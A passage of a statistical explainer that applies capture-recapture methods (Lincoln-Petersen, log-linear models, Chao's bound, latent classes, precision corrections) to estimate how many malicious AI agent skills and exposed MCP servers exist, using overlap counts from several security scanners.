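| 0.35 | 650 | 350 | 64 | 714 |
| 0.25 (independent lists) | 750 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 900 | 100 | 1,600 | 2,500 |

The estimate is lowest when the lists have missed the most. Two scanners that look for the same well-known attack will flag mostly the same items, and this overlap will make it seem that little remains to be found.

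Positive dependence means that being on one list makes an item more likely to be on the other. It often arises because the same person supplies both lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes doctors who code diagnoses for the hospital database and are often also responsible for notifying the disease register. A case they overlook is missing from both.

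Negative dependence can produce impossibly high totals. The two scanners in the December 2025 study by Liu, Wang and colleagues had only 128 flagged skills in common, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from their lists is about 116,000 vulnerable skills in a collection of 31,132. The scanners mostly looked for different things, so neither list was a sample of what the other scanner was designed to find.

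Hammond and colleagues simulated milder dependence by making the odds of being on the second list twice as high for items on the first list as for other items. With 1,000 items and reaches of 80% and 70%, the estimate averaged 958, and 95% of the simulated estimates fell between 938 and 979. The error is only 4% because these lists are nearly complete, as lists for a national census can be. Dependence of the same strength gives an estimate of about 854 when both reaches are 50%, and about 592 when both are 10%. In each case the true number of items on neither list is twice the estimated number, so the error is largest for scans that find only a small part of what exists.

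Lists can be dependent even if their makers never see each other's work. Suppose that half of 1,000 malicious skills are crude and half are well disguised. Two teams, working separately, each find 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the disguised ones. Each list has a reach of 0.5, and the share of skills on both lists is (0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.34. The estimate is 735 instead of 1,000 because both teams tend to miss the same skills.

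Suppose instead that the second team opens a random half of the registry and judges every skill in it correctly. It finds 50% of each kind, so the share on both lists becomes (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 and the estimate is 1,000. Visibility therefore has to be equal on only one of the lists. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) gives a slightly weaker sufficient condition, that an item's chance of being on one list is uncorrelated with its chance of being on the other.

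### How many skills existed in March 2026

The formula can also estimate the size of a frame, the denominator of a prevalence. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected skills from three marketplaces and from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. For each source they report how many skills they retrieved and how many they added to the collection after removing exact copies of skills from the other sources. The difference is the overlap with the sources above it:

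| Source | Retrieved | Added | Already in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 | 0 |
| SkillsDirectory | 17,611 | 17,611 | 0 |
| skills.sh | 125,928 | 112,231 | 13,697 |
| GitHub | 136,095 | 91,583 | 44,512 |

The three marketplaces together hold 146,597 distinct skills, the GitHub crawl holds 136,095, and 44,512 are in both. The estimated total is 146,597 × 136,095 / 44,512, or about 448,000 public skills, compared with the 238,180 that Holzbauer and colleagues saw. By this estimate, the marketplaces covered 33% of all public skills and the GitHub crawl covered 30%.

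The subtraction is correct only if the retrieved counts already exclude copies within a source. They probably do, because the two batches in the skills.sh count add up to 132,822, more than the 125,928 reported. If 10,000 of the 44,512 were repeats within GitHub, the estimate would rise to about 536,000.

The 95% interval runs from about 445,000 to 451,000, which is far too narrow because skills enter these lists a repository at a time. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) describes another crawl of GitHub in which a single contributor accounted for 17,284 of the skills, or 12.9%. Finding or missing one such contributor can change the estimated total by more than the width of the interval.

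A bigger problem is that the marketplaces are not independent of GitHub, since SkillsDirectory and skills.sh mostly point to repositories there. Skills.sh adds a skill when somebody installs it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on, while Holzbauer and colleagues looked for GitHub repositories in public records of activity. Both lists are therefore more likely to include busy repositories than ones that nobody uses or updates, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

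ClawHub has the opposite effect because it hosts its own files, so a GitHub search can find a ClawHub skill only if someone has also put a copy there. If none of the 44,512 shared skills came from ClawHub, the estimate from the other two marketplaces and GitHub is 397,000, and adding ClawHub's 16,755 skills brings the total to about 414,000. Treating ClawHub separately therefore lowers the estimate by 8% at most.

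Other pairs of lists from the same data give very different estimates. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory together hold 34,366 skills and share 13,697 with skills.sh, which implies a total of about 316,000. If the assumptions held, this figure would be within a few thousand of 448,000. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory have no skills in common, so comparing them with each other gives an infinite Lincoln-Petersen estimate and a Chapman estimate of 295 million. The two marketplaces hardly draw on the same population, and a small-sample correction like Chapman's can't fix that.

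Exact matching adds another error. Holzbauer and colleagues matched skills by content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes completely if anyone edits a single character. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes a copied Anthropic skill whose hash changed after one edit, although the two texts scored about 0.98 out of 1 for similarity. If a marketplace points to the original and the GitHub crawl finds only the edited copy, the two count as different skills and the overlap is undercounted by one.

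Later collections are larger. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had more than a million open-source skills by June, and *GitSkills* (2026) has the commit history of 458,548 skill files. Neither total can be used to check the March estimate, because the number of public skills was growing so quickly. But the commit histories record when each file first appeared, so counting the files that already existed in March would give a minimum for that month. This count would miss any files that publishers had since deleted.

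At least 238,180 distinct skills were public in March 2026, and the true number was probably some hundreds of thousands. That statement is currently better supported than the estimate of 448,000. The dependence on GitHub is a reason to suspect that the estimate is too low, but we don't know by how much.

### One scanner, run twice

Running the same scanner twice also produces two overlapping lists. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for MCP servers that anyone on the internet can reach, using a program called Petrel. It gathers candidate addresses from eleven sources:

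- a public log of website certificates (crt.sh)
- two sites where developers share their work (GitHub and Hugging Face)
- two package registries (npm and PyPI)
- three MCP directories (Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP)
- three services that scan the whole internet (Censys, FOFA and Shodan)

Petrel then sends each candidate the opening message of the protocol and counts it as confirmed if it replies as an MCP server should.

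The run of 21 July 2026 confirmed 464 servers and the run of 24 July confirmed 296; 271 servers appeared in both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 464 × 296 / 271, or about 507, with a 95% interval of roughly 495 to 518. But the campaign of four runs, which began on 15 July, confirmed 640 different servers, and a Censys search in May had returned about 21,000 results.

The estimate of 507 is lower than 640 partly because it refers to a population at one time, whereas 640 counts every server that Petrel confirmed on any of four days. The last two runs confirmed 489 of these servers, so 151 appeared only in the first two. The first two runs confirmed at most 212 different servers, so at least 71% of those were missing from both later runs.

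Between the last two runs, 193 of the 464 servers (41.6%) disappeared. Padilla attributes this to short-lived deployments, such as test servers that developers soon shut down. If so, the population was not closed. When servers vanish at random and no new ones arrive, the second list and the overlap shrink in the same proportion, so the estimate stays right for the earlier date. But if new servers replace the ones that leave, they lengthen the second list without adding to the overlap. With full replacement and 58.4% of servers surviving, the estimate would be 1.7 times the true number.

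Petrel did not record full replacement, since the last run found only 25 new servers. Either the population shrank by more than a third in three days or, more plausibly, the last run failed to confirm many servers that were still running. The number of candidates rose slightly between the two runs, and the confirmed count had more than tripled, from 140 to 464, in the three days before. Swings that large probably come at least partly from the scanner, so 41.6% is better read as a mixture of closures and missed servers than as a closure rate. Correcting the estimate would require other evidence of what share of the servers on the first list still existed. Mirzaee and colleagues include that share in their formula as a retention probability.

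Turnover cannot explain the gap between 507 and 21,000, because it would have made the estimate too high. If the two runs had been independent samples of 21,000 servers, they would have had about seven servers in common instead of 271. They shared so many because both used the same eleven sources, the same search terms and the same test. A server that none of those searches could find could not appear on either list, and neither could one that required a login before answering, because Petrel did not count such servers as confirmed. Petrel also took no more than 500 results from each Censys query, so most of the servers in Censys may never have become candidates.

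The 21,000 also isn't the true number, because it counts search results from two months earlier. Some of those may have been dead or led to the same server, and Petrel's test would have rejected others. But even if only one in ten was a working server of the kind Petrel counts, there were about 2,100, four times the estimate. Repeating a scan measures how consistently the scanner finds the servers it can reach, so 507 estimates only how many servers were within its reach.

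A second list is useful only if it was compiled by a different method from the first. Petrel's sources would serve better than its runs, since servers end up in a certificate log and in a directory that people submit entries to for different reasons, but the published totals merge all eleven sources. With a record of which source supplied each server, an analyst could make a separate estimate from each pair of sources. If those estimates differed widely, that would reveal dependence between sources, which no single pair can show.

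## Three or more lists: dependence and unequal visibility

A third list raises the number of counts from three to seven. The extra counts let an analyst measure some of the dependence between lists and partly adjust for unequal visibility, which statisticians call heterogeneity. The size of the adjustment depends on the statistical model, and on real data, estimates from different models can differ by tens of thousands of items.

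### Seven counts and a blank

An item can be on all three lists, on two of them, on only one or on none, which makes eight possible patterns. The lists show how many items have each pattern except the last, being on none of the lists, which is the unseen cell.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published such a table for the 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. Three scanners had checked them:

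| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 |
| Static analysis only | 805 |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 |
| All three | 468 |
| None | 31,853 |

VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills as suspicious or malicious, static analysis flagged 4,434, and SkillSpector flagged 32,856, almost half the registry. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 29,153 (82%) were flagged by only one. OpenClaw, which runs the registry, had expected the three sets of results to mostly overlap.

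The scanners' findings overlap so little because the scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and to services that rate the reputation of web addresses. The antivirus engines can't judge whether an agent needs the authority a skill asks for. Static analysis searches the skill's code and text for patterns such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, combines fixed rules with a language model to assess the skill's instructions and declared abilities, but it has no information about a file's reputation as malware. It warns about things like excessive permissions, and Koc and colleagues stress that these warnings are not accusations.

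The "none" row counts the 31,853 skills that no scanner flagged, and the unseen cell is the dangerous skills among them. Unlike the fish in a lake, ClawHub's skills are all listed in a catalogue. Each scanner ran on about 98% of them, and Koc and colleagues count a missing result as no flag. Any dangerous skill that every scanner missed is therefore in the "none" row, so an estimate of the unseen cell above 31,853 must be wrong.

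Applying capture-recapture to this table requires assuming that every flag is correct and that the three scanners look for the same kind of skill. Both assumptions are doubtful, but they allow a comparison of the methods on one set of real counts.

### Three pairs, three totals

The simplest use of a third list is to repeat the two-list estimate for each pair:

| Pair | Flagged by both | Estimated total |
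|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 39,500 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 52,200 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 41,500 |

If the lists were independent, these would be three estimates of the same number. The usual margin of error is about 2,800 for the first pair, 1,000 for the second and 600 for the third, so chance cannot explain the gap between 41,500 and 52,200. At least one pair is dependent, but the totals alone don't show which, because the gap could come from negative dependence in a pair with a high total or positive dependence in a pair with a low one.

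### Log-linear models

A log-linear model handles all seven counts at once. Let *a* be 1 for items on the first list and 0 for the others, and let *b* and *c* do the same for the second and third lists. If *m* is the expected number of items with a given pattern, the model that *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* (2013) sets out for three lists is

log *m* = *u* + *u*₁*a* + *u*₂*b* + *u*₃*c* + *u*₁₂*ab* + *u*₁₃*ac* + *u*₂₃*bc*.

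The terms *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ allow the lists to cover different numbers of items. The next three terms are pairwise interactions. A positive *u*₁₂ means that more items are on both the first and second lists than if the two were independent, and a negative *u*₁₂ means that fewer are. For an item on no list, *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, so every term except *u* is zero and the estimate of the unseen cell is exp(*u*).

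The independence model leaves out the pairwise interactions. Fitted to the ClawHub counts, it puts the total at about 46,900 and the unseen cell at 11,300. Unlike independence between two lists, this model can be tested, because it fits seven counts with only four parameters. It fails the test. It predicts that all three scanners would flag 346 skills, but they flagged 468. It also predicts about 1,420 skills flagged only by VirusTotal, but there were 1,821.

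With the pairwise interactions included, the model has seven parameters for seven counts and fits them perfectly. An eighth parameter, for a three-way interaction, would leave the unseen cell undetermined. Analysts, including Hammond and colleagues, usually set the three-way interaction to zero. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* traces this assumption to the statistician Stephen Fienberg's 1972 work.

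Among the skills that SkillSpector flagged, VirusTotal and static analysis have a mild positive dependence, with an odds ratio of 1.45. Of the skills in this group that VirusTotal also flagged, static analysis flagged 468 and passed 2,818, so the odds of a static analysis flag were 0.166. Of those that VirusTotal passed, static analysis flagged 3,043 and passed 26,527, so the odds were 0.115.

Setting the three-way interaction to zero means that the odds ratio between VirusTotal's and static analysis's flags is also 1.45 among the skills SkillSpector did not flag. Of those skills, 118 have both flags, 1,821 have only VirusTotal's, 805 have only static analysis's, and an unknown number *x* have neither. Solving 118 × *x* / (1,821 × 805) = 1.45 (1.4477 before rounding) gives about 18,000. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) points out that assuming no three-way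 interaction is weaker than assuming independence, which would require both odds ratios to be 1.

In general, write *x*₁₁₀ for the number of items on the first and second lists but not the third, and so on. The formula is then

*x*₀₀₀ = (*x*₁₁₁ × *x*₁₀₀ × *x*₀₁₀ × *x*₀₀₁) / (*x*₁₁₀ × *x*₁₀₁ × *x*₀₁₁).

The estimated number of items on none of the lists is the product of the counts of items on exactly one or all three lists, divided by the product of the counts of items on exactly two. For ClawHub this is (468 × 1,821 × 805 × 26,527) / (118 × 2,818 × 3,043) = 17,985, which brings the estimated total to about 53,600. The result is the same whichever pair of scanners the calculation starts from.

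The variance of the estimate's logarithm is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the seven counts, which gives a 95% interval of about 14,400 to 22,500. Almost two thirds of that variance comes from the smallest count, the 118 skills that only VirusTotal and static analysis flagged. A large table can therefore produce an imprecise estimate if one pattern is rare.

### Dropping an interaction

Models with fewer interactions give more precise estimates, as *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* notes. Sometimes there is a reason to drop an interaction in advance. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) gives the example of three successive surveys, where the first may well affect the second, and the second the third, but the first has little direct effect on the third.

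ClawHub has no such order, but the counts suggest which interaction to drop. The odds ratio is 2.56 for static analysis and SkillSpector but only 1.05 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and a difference that small from 1 could easily be due to chance. Without the interaction between VirusTotal and SkillSpector, the formula becomes *x*₁₀₀ × *x*₀₀₁ / *x*₁₀₁, or 1,821 × 26,527 / 2,818, which gives an estimate of about 17,100 for the unseen cell. The 95% interval narrows to between 16,100 and 18,200.

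Many analysts would report the narrower interval, since the simpler model fits the seven counts about as well. That interval is narrower partly because it doesn't depend on the count of 118. But both intervals account only for random variation in the counts and assume that the three-way interaction is exactly zero.

Unequal visibility can create a three-way interaction even when the lists don't influence each other. In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious skills, half were crude and half well disguised, and each team found 80% of the crude ones and 20% of the disguised ones. Two such lists gave an estimate of 735. With a third team of the same kind, the log-linear formula gives exactly 1,000, but only because 80% and 20% happen to be symmetric around 50%. If each team finds 60% of the crude skills and 10% of the disguised ones, the formula gives about 770. The pairwise interactions account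 for some of the effect of unequal visibility, but the estimate still omits about 230 skills, most of them disguised.

Analysts can reduce this error by dividing the items into groups with more uniform visibility and estimating each group separately. *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) extends the three-list model in this way to groups such as regions. ClawHub skills could naturally be divided into those with code files (6,785 in the published data) and those without, because antivirus engines have much more to examine in the first group. The published table of scanner patterns does not make this division, but anyone could make it using the underlying public dataset.

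### Items seen once and items seen twice

*Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) uses the number of items found once and the number found twice to put a lower bound on the number never found. It relies on the idea that items found once resemble the missed items more closely than items found many times do. The estimate does not require anyone to know which items are hard to find.

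Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, give the derivation. Suppose there are *T* lists, and that item *i* has the same probability *pᵢ* of being on each of them, independently. Different items can have different probabilities. Summing over all items, the expected numbers on no list, on one and on two are

- *f*₀ = Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵀ
- *f*₁ = *T* × Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᵀ⁻¹
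- *f*₂ = [*T*(*T* − 1) / 2] × Σ *pᵢ*²(1 − *pᵢ*)ᵀ⁻²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the first sum times the third is at least the square of the second. Rearranging gives

*f*₀ ≥ [(*T* − 1) / *T*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

The lower bound equals the true number if every item is equally visible; otherwise the true number is higher. In the two examples of crude and disguised skills, the bound gives totals of 820 and about 706, both below the true 1,000.

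On ClawHub, 29,153 skills have one flag and 5,979 have two, so the formula gives a lower bound of 47,400 for the unseen cell, but only 31,853 skills have no flag. Chao's original version omits the factor (*T* − 1) / *T*, which is close to 1 when there are many lists, and gives 71,100. That version was meant for items with a small chance of being on each list, and Chao recommended at least five lists.

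A minimum higher than the largest possible value shows that an assumption is false, in this case that a skill is equally likely to be on each list. SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills as VirusTotal and over seven times as many as static analysis. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, 26,527 were flagged by SkillSpector. The formula treats these single flags as evidence that dangerous skills are hard to find, but most of them reflect how readily SkillSpector issues warnings. Aleshin-Guendel (2020), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Class Models for Multiple-Systems Estimation*, considers the assumption plausible when researchers can design the traps, but usually not for lists of people that organisations happened to collect. Security scanners' results are more like those lists.

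### Allowing for unequal reach

The lower bound has a variant for lists of unequal reach. Suppose that an item's odds of being on a list are the product of two numbers, one for the item's visibility and one for the list's reach. The same inequality then applies to each pair of lists. It says that the unseen cell is at least the number of items on only the first list, times the number on only the second, divided by the number on those two and no other. Combining the three pairs gives

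*f*₀ ≥ (*x*₁₀₀*x*₀₁₀ + *x*₁₀₀*x*₀₀₁ + *x*₀₁₀*x*₀₀₁) / *f*₂.

For ClawHub this is about 11,900, or a total of 47,500. The formula would give the same answer as the equal-reach one if the three lists had equal numbers of single flags. *Rcapture* (Baillargeon and Rivest, 2007) describes software that fits this variant as a log-linear model, which gives about 11,800.

The result is possible, but the model behind it does not fit well. If visibility and reach simply multiplied, the three pairs should give about the same bound. Instead, VirusTotal and static analysis give 12,400, VirusTotal and SkillSpector give 17,100, and static analysis and SkillSpector give 7,000. The figure of 11,900 is a weighted average of these three bounds.

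The reason is that the multiplying model assumes a skill that is unusually easy for one scanner to catch is also unusually easy for the others, but here a skill's visibility depends on the scanner. The registry's reviewing system, ClawScan, judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them (73%) and SkillSpector only 14 (7%), although SkillSpector flags far more skills overall. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019) describes the same difficulty with lists of people, and concludes that traditional models from animal studies are unsuitable when different lists favour different cases.

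A lower bound also doesn't show how far above it the true number is. *Rcapture* includes two models that produce an estimate instead of a minimum by assuming a particular distribution of visibility. On the ClawHub counts, the one based on a Poisson distribution gives an unseen cell of about 14,400, and Darroch's, based on a normal distribution, gives about 17,400. Both fit the seven observed counts exactly as well as the lower-bound model does, so the counts give no reason to prefer any of the three. Baillargeon and Rivest warn that even when Chao's model fits well, the lower bound may still be far from the true number.

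### Latent classes

Latent-class models allow for lists that tend to catch different kinds of items. They divide the population into unobserved classes, and the probability that an item appears on each list depends on its class. Within a class, the lists are independent. For example, one class could contain skills with infected files, which VirusTotal usually catches and SkillSpector seldom does. Another could contain skills that request too much authority, for which the reverse is true.

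Daniel Manrique-Vallier proposed the most widely used version in 2016. It allows infinitely many classes in principle, but the software sets a maximum. It starts from broad prior distributions for the population size and the other unknowns, then samples combinations of values compatible with the lists. If a few classes are enough to describe the data, nearly all items end up in those few. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* explains that the analyst does not have to choose the number of classes, and that the method works well with tables in which many patterns are rare.

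Aleshin-Guendel found that a latent-class model determines the unseen cell only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Two classes therefore need four lists, and the software's default maximum of five classes needs ten. Counting parameters does not reveal whether the unseen cell is determined. With four lists and three classes, the model has 14 parameters for 14 independent quantities in the observed table, yet different values of the unseen cell can fit the same data.

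Three lists are enough for only one class, which is the independence model that ClawHub's counts have already ruled out. With two classes, the model can fit the seven counts perfectly in very different ways. Two of the solutions are:

| Unseen cell | Class | Share of the population | VirusTotal flags | Static analysis flags | SkillSpector flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,985 | More visible | 16.5% | 13.6% | 45.6% | 81.3% |
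| 17,985 | Less visible | 83.5% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 57.4% |
| 31,853 | More visible | 38.2% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 80.2% |
| 31,853 | Less visible | 61.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 29.3% |

In the first solution, the scanners missed 17,985 skills of the kind being counted. In the second, every skill they did not flag was of that kind. An unseen cell of 40,000 also fits the data perfectly, although it is impossible here. More skills in the same proportions would not help choose between these solutions, because they all predict those proportions.

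The software will nevertheless produce an estimate and an interval from three lists. Aleshin-Guendel mentions a study of hidden populations in Uganda that used three lists and allowed ten classes. In such a case the data alone cannot determine the estimate, so it depends partly on the prior distributions, and an interval may look informative only because of them.

The method can be unstable with more lists too. *Model fitting in Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) applied it to records of trafficking victims in the Netherlands, for which two ranges of totals were plausible. The method settled on the higher range with the full data but the lower range with a five-list version. For the British data, it gave much the same results as another Bayesian method once the researchers left out one list. Repeating the analysis with different sets of lists is therefore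 a useful check, although agreement would not prove that the estimate is right.

### What the registry's verdicts add

The same seven counts from ClawHub give these results:

| Method | Assumption | Unseen cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence model | All skills are equally visible and the lists are independent | 11,300 | 46,900 |
| Log-linear, all pairwise interactions | Each pair's dependence is the same on and off the third list | 18,000 | 53,600 |
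| Log-linear, one interaction dropped | As above, and VirusTotal and SkillSpector are independent once static analysis is taken into account | 17,100 | 52,700 |
| Chao, equal reach | A skill is equally likely to be on each list | At least 47,400 (impossible) | At least 83,000 |
| Chao, unequal reach | Visibility and reach multiply | At least 11,900 | At least 47,500 |
| Two latent classes | Lists are independent within each class | 18,000, 31,900 and others | 53,600, 67,500 and others |

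Of the methods that give a single possible answer, the log-linear model with all pairwise interactions assumes the least about how the scanners relate to each other. But its total of 53,600 skills is 79% of the registry, which is far too high to be the prevalence of malicious skills. Most of the flags come from SkillSpector, which flags many skills for being powerful rather than malicious. For example, one skill openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a score of 100 because it uses the login from the user's desktop session, while ClawScan classified it as clean.

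Koc and colleagues make no estimate of this kind. They write, "Rather than estimating malicious-skill prevalence, we study scanner disagreement". Their reason is that a flag is evidence of a problem but does not confirm one. Estimating prevalence requires knowing which flags are right, whereas counting how often two scanners disagree does not.

They do publish ClawScan's verdicts. In more than 99% of cases the language model GPT-5.5 made the decision, after seeing the scanners' results and other evidence such as the skill's origin and moderation history. Here is how the verdicts divide the flagged and unflagged skills:

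| Verdict | At least one flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15,273 | 26,470 | 41,743 |
| Suspicious | 20,171 | 5,333 | 25,504 |
| Malicious | 156 | 50 | 206 |

By these verdicts, 5,383 of the unflagged skills were suspicious or malicious, less than a third of the log-linear model's estimate of 18,000 for the unseen cell. One likely reason for the gap is false flags, which tend to push an estimate towards the size of the whole registry. ClawScan cleared 43% of the flagged skills. But its verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because "suspicious" means that somebody should review the skill before trusting it, and Koc and colleagues caution that another model might set a different threshold between clean and suspicious.

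The verdicts also make it possible to repeat the two-list estimate for a narrower target. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and static analysis flagged 26. Koc and colleagues report that at least one of the two flagged 74.8%, or 154 skills, so both must have flagged 22. The estimate is 150 × 26 / 22, or about 177, which is 14% below the 206 that ClawScan identified. The same calculation for the suspicious skills gives about 21,000, roughly 17% below the 25,504 with that verdict.

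Both estimates are too low, as we would expect with positive dependence, but they are much closer to the verdicts than the estimates from raw flags are. This comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. ClawScan saw the scanners' results before deciding, so it may have been more inclined to clear a skill that none of them had flagged. If it cleared some malicious skills this way, the true total is above 206 and the estimate of 177 is even further below it.

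## False alarms and mismatched records

Capture-recapture assumes that every entry on a list is a genuine member of the population. Raw scanner flags include false alarms, and a false-alarm rate of a few per cent can make an estimate tens of times too high. Mistakes in deciding which records describe the same item also distort the estimate, though usually by less.

### How false alarms enter the formula

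Suppose two scanners flag tools at random, the first flagging a share *f*₁ of *N* tools and the second a share *f*₂. They will both flag about *N* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ of them. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then *Nf*₁ × *Nf*₂ / (*Nf*₁*f*₂) = *N*, the number of tools scanned. This is the correct result, because the formula estimates the size of the population from which both lists are drawn, which here is the whole registry.

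Real scanners are better than random. Let *D* of the *N* tools be dangerous, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the scanners' sensitivities, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ now be their false-alarm rates, the shares of harmless tools they flag. If the scanners err independently, the expected counts are

- *n*₁ = *s*₁*D* + *f*₁(*N* − *D*)
- *n*₂ = *s*₂*D* + *f*₂(*N* − *D*)
- *m* = *s*₁*s*₂*D* + *f*₁*f*₂(*N* − *D*)

In a collection of 10,000 tools, 100 of them dangerous, two scanners with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would each flag 575 tools, of which 80 are dangerous and 495 harmless. Both scanners would flag the same 64 dangerous tools and about 25 of the same harmless ones. This overlap of about 89 gives an estimate of about 3,725 dangerous tools, with a usual 95% interval of roughly 3,050 to 4,340, far above the true count of 100. If reviewers first remove the harmless tools from both lists, the estimate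 is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100.

| Specificity of both scanners | Flags from each | Shared flags | Estimated dangerous tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 90 | 64 | 126 |
| 99% | 179 | 65 | 493 |
| 95% | 575 | 89 | 3,725 |
| 80% | 2,060 | 460 | 9,225 |

The estimate rises steeply because false alarms lengthen both lists, and the formula multiplies their lengths. The overlap hardly grows, since independent scanners seldom flag the same harmless tool.

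When two scanners make the same mistakes, the error is smaller but harder to notice. If both flag the same 495 harmless tools, the overlap is 559 and the estimate is about 591, close to the 595 tools that are either dangerous or wrongly flagged. That is about six times the true number, but it is plausible for a registry of 10,000 tools.

### Correcting for precision

Precision, which medical researchers call positive predictive value, is the share of a list's entries that are genuine. When only one of two lists contains false entries, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / precision. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* credits this result to Brenner and notes that multiplying the estimate by the precision corrects it. In the example, if the second list held only the 80 confirmed tools, the estimate would be 575 × 80 / 64, or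 about 719. The first list's precision is 80/575, or 13.9%, so the corrected estimate is 100.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, give a large example from a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They looked for cases where one file uses a definition or theorem from another. For 1,000 randomly chosen files, the compiled code recorded 74,660 such uses, which they treated as the true total. A simple text search returned 14,704, of which 12,025 were correct, a precision of 81.8%. Treating the two as overlapping lists gives an estimate of about 91,300, which is too high by the expected factor of 1 / 0.818, or 1.22. The 95% interval, 90,654 to 91,930, excludes the true total. The text search found only 16% of the uses, but this does not affect the estimate, because missed uses shorten the list and the overlap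 in the same proportion.

When both lists contain false entries, multiplying by both precisions is not enough. In the worked example this would give 72 instead of 100, because some false alarms are also in the overlap. The full correction needs a third precision, *π*₁₂, for the shared entries:

*N̂* = (*π*₁*n*₁ × *π*₂*n*₂) / (*π*₁₂*m*).

Here *π*₁ and *π*₂ are each 13.9% and *π*₁₂ is 72%. People have to estimate the precisions by checking samples of the entries. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this for breast cancer recurrences in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*.

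The correction can be very large. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, McBurney, Kwong and colleagues (2023) counted whooping cough cases using case reports, laboratory results and health-service records. Many episodes appeared only as a code on a doctor's bill. Validation against medical records suggested that 91% of these were false, so the researchers removed that share at random. Among patients aged one or over, this reduced the recorded cases from 48,676 to 8,828 and the estimated total from 132,528 to 20,490. The interval around the uncorrected estimate started at 100,384, so it excluded the corrected total.

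An approach that takes less work is to require more evidence before adding an entry to a list. *Capture-recapture methodology to study rare conditions using surveillance data* proposes counting a patient only after one hospital diagnosis or two outpatient ones. An analyst could similarly require two separate alerts from the same scanner. But requiring both scanners to agree would not work, because the two lists would then contain only shared items and the estimate would equal the number of shared items.

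### Five scanners on Skills.sh

False entries tend to appear on only one list, which inflates Chao's lower bound because the formula squares the number of items found once. Holzbauer and colleagues published counts that show this effect, from a comparison of five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Three (agent-trust-hub, Snyk and Socket) supply the marketplace's own security reports. The others were Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and a classifier that the researchers built on the language model GPT-5.3.

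The scanners raised 11,747 flags on 8,402 skills. The last column below shows roughly what would have happened if five equally active scanners had scattered the same number of flags at random:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 17,230 |
| One | 6,032 | 8,170 |
| Two | 1,629 | 1,550 |
| Three | 540 | 150 |
| Four | 168 | 7 |
| Five | 33 | Less than 1 |

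Chao's formula uses the numbers of skills with one flag and with two to estimate how many malicious skills no scanner flagged. The estimate is at least 8,900, or 11,200 with the original version of the formula. Adding the 8,402 flagged skills brings the total to between 17,300 and 19,600, which would make 64% to 72% of all the skills malicious. Applied to the random flags in the last column, the formula would estimate that all 27,111 skills are malicious.

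The scanners agreed more often than chance would predict, so their flags are not entirely random. But the agreement may come from ordinary features that look risky, such as an installation command that downloads and runs a script.

To find out how many flags were justified, Holzbauer and colleagues examined the software projects around flagged skills. They started with 8,153 pairs, each made up of a skill and a GitHub repository, from all their sources except ClawHub. For every pair, Cisco's scanner had reported a high or critical problem and the GPT-5.3 classifier had given a high risk score. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and downloaded the repositories for 2,887; the rest could not be downloaded. A language model then judged whether the skill fitted the project's documentation and code, and whether the project looked malicious. Of these 2,887 pairs, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

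If the same share applied to the 2,370 Skills.sh skills with at least two flags, about 12 would be suspicious, far fewer than 17,300. However, the review did not cover skills with fewer than two flags.

The 0.52% figure is probably too low. The researchers counted a pairing as suspicious only if the skill matched its repository and the repository looked malicious without being a security tool, so a malicious skill inside an unrelated, harmless project would not count. Another 121 pairings (4.2%) had a low overall score, meaning the skill fitted its repository poorly or the project was immature. Counting all of those as suspicious would raise the share to at most 4.7%.

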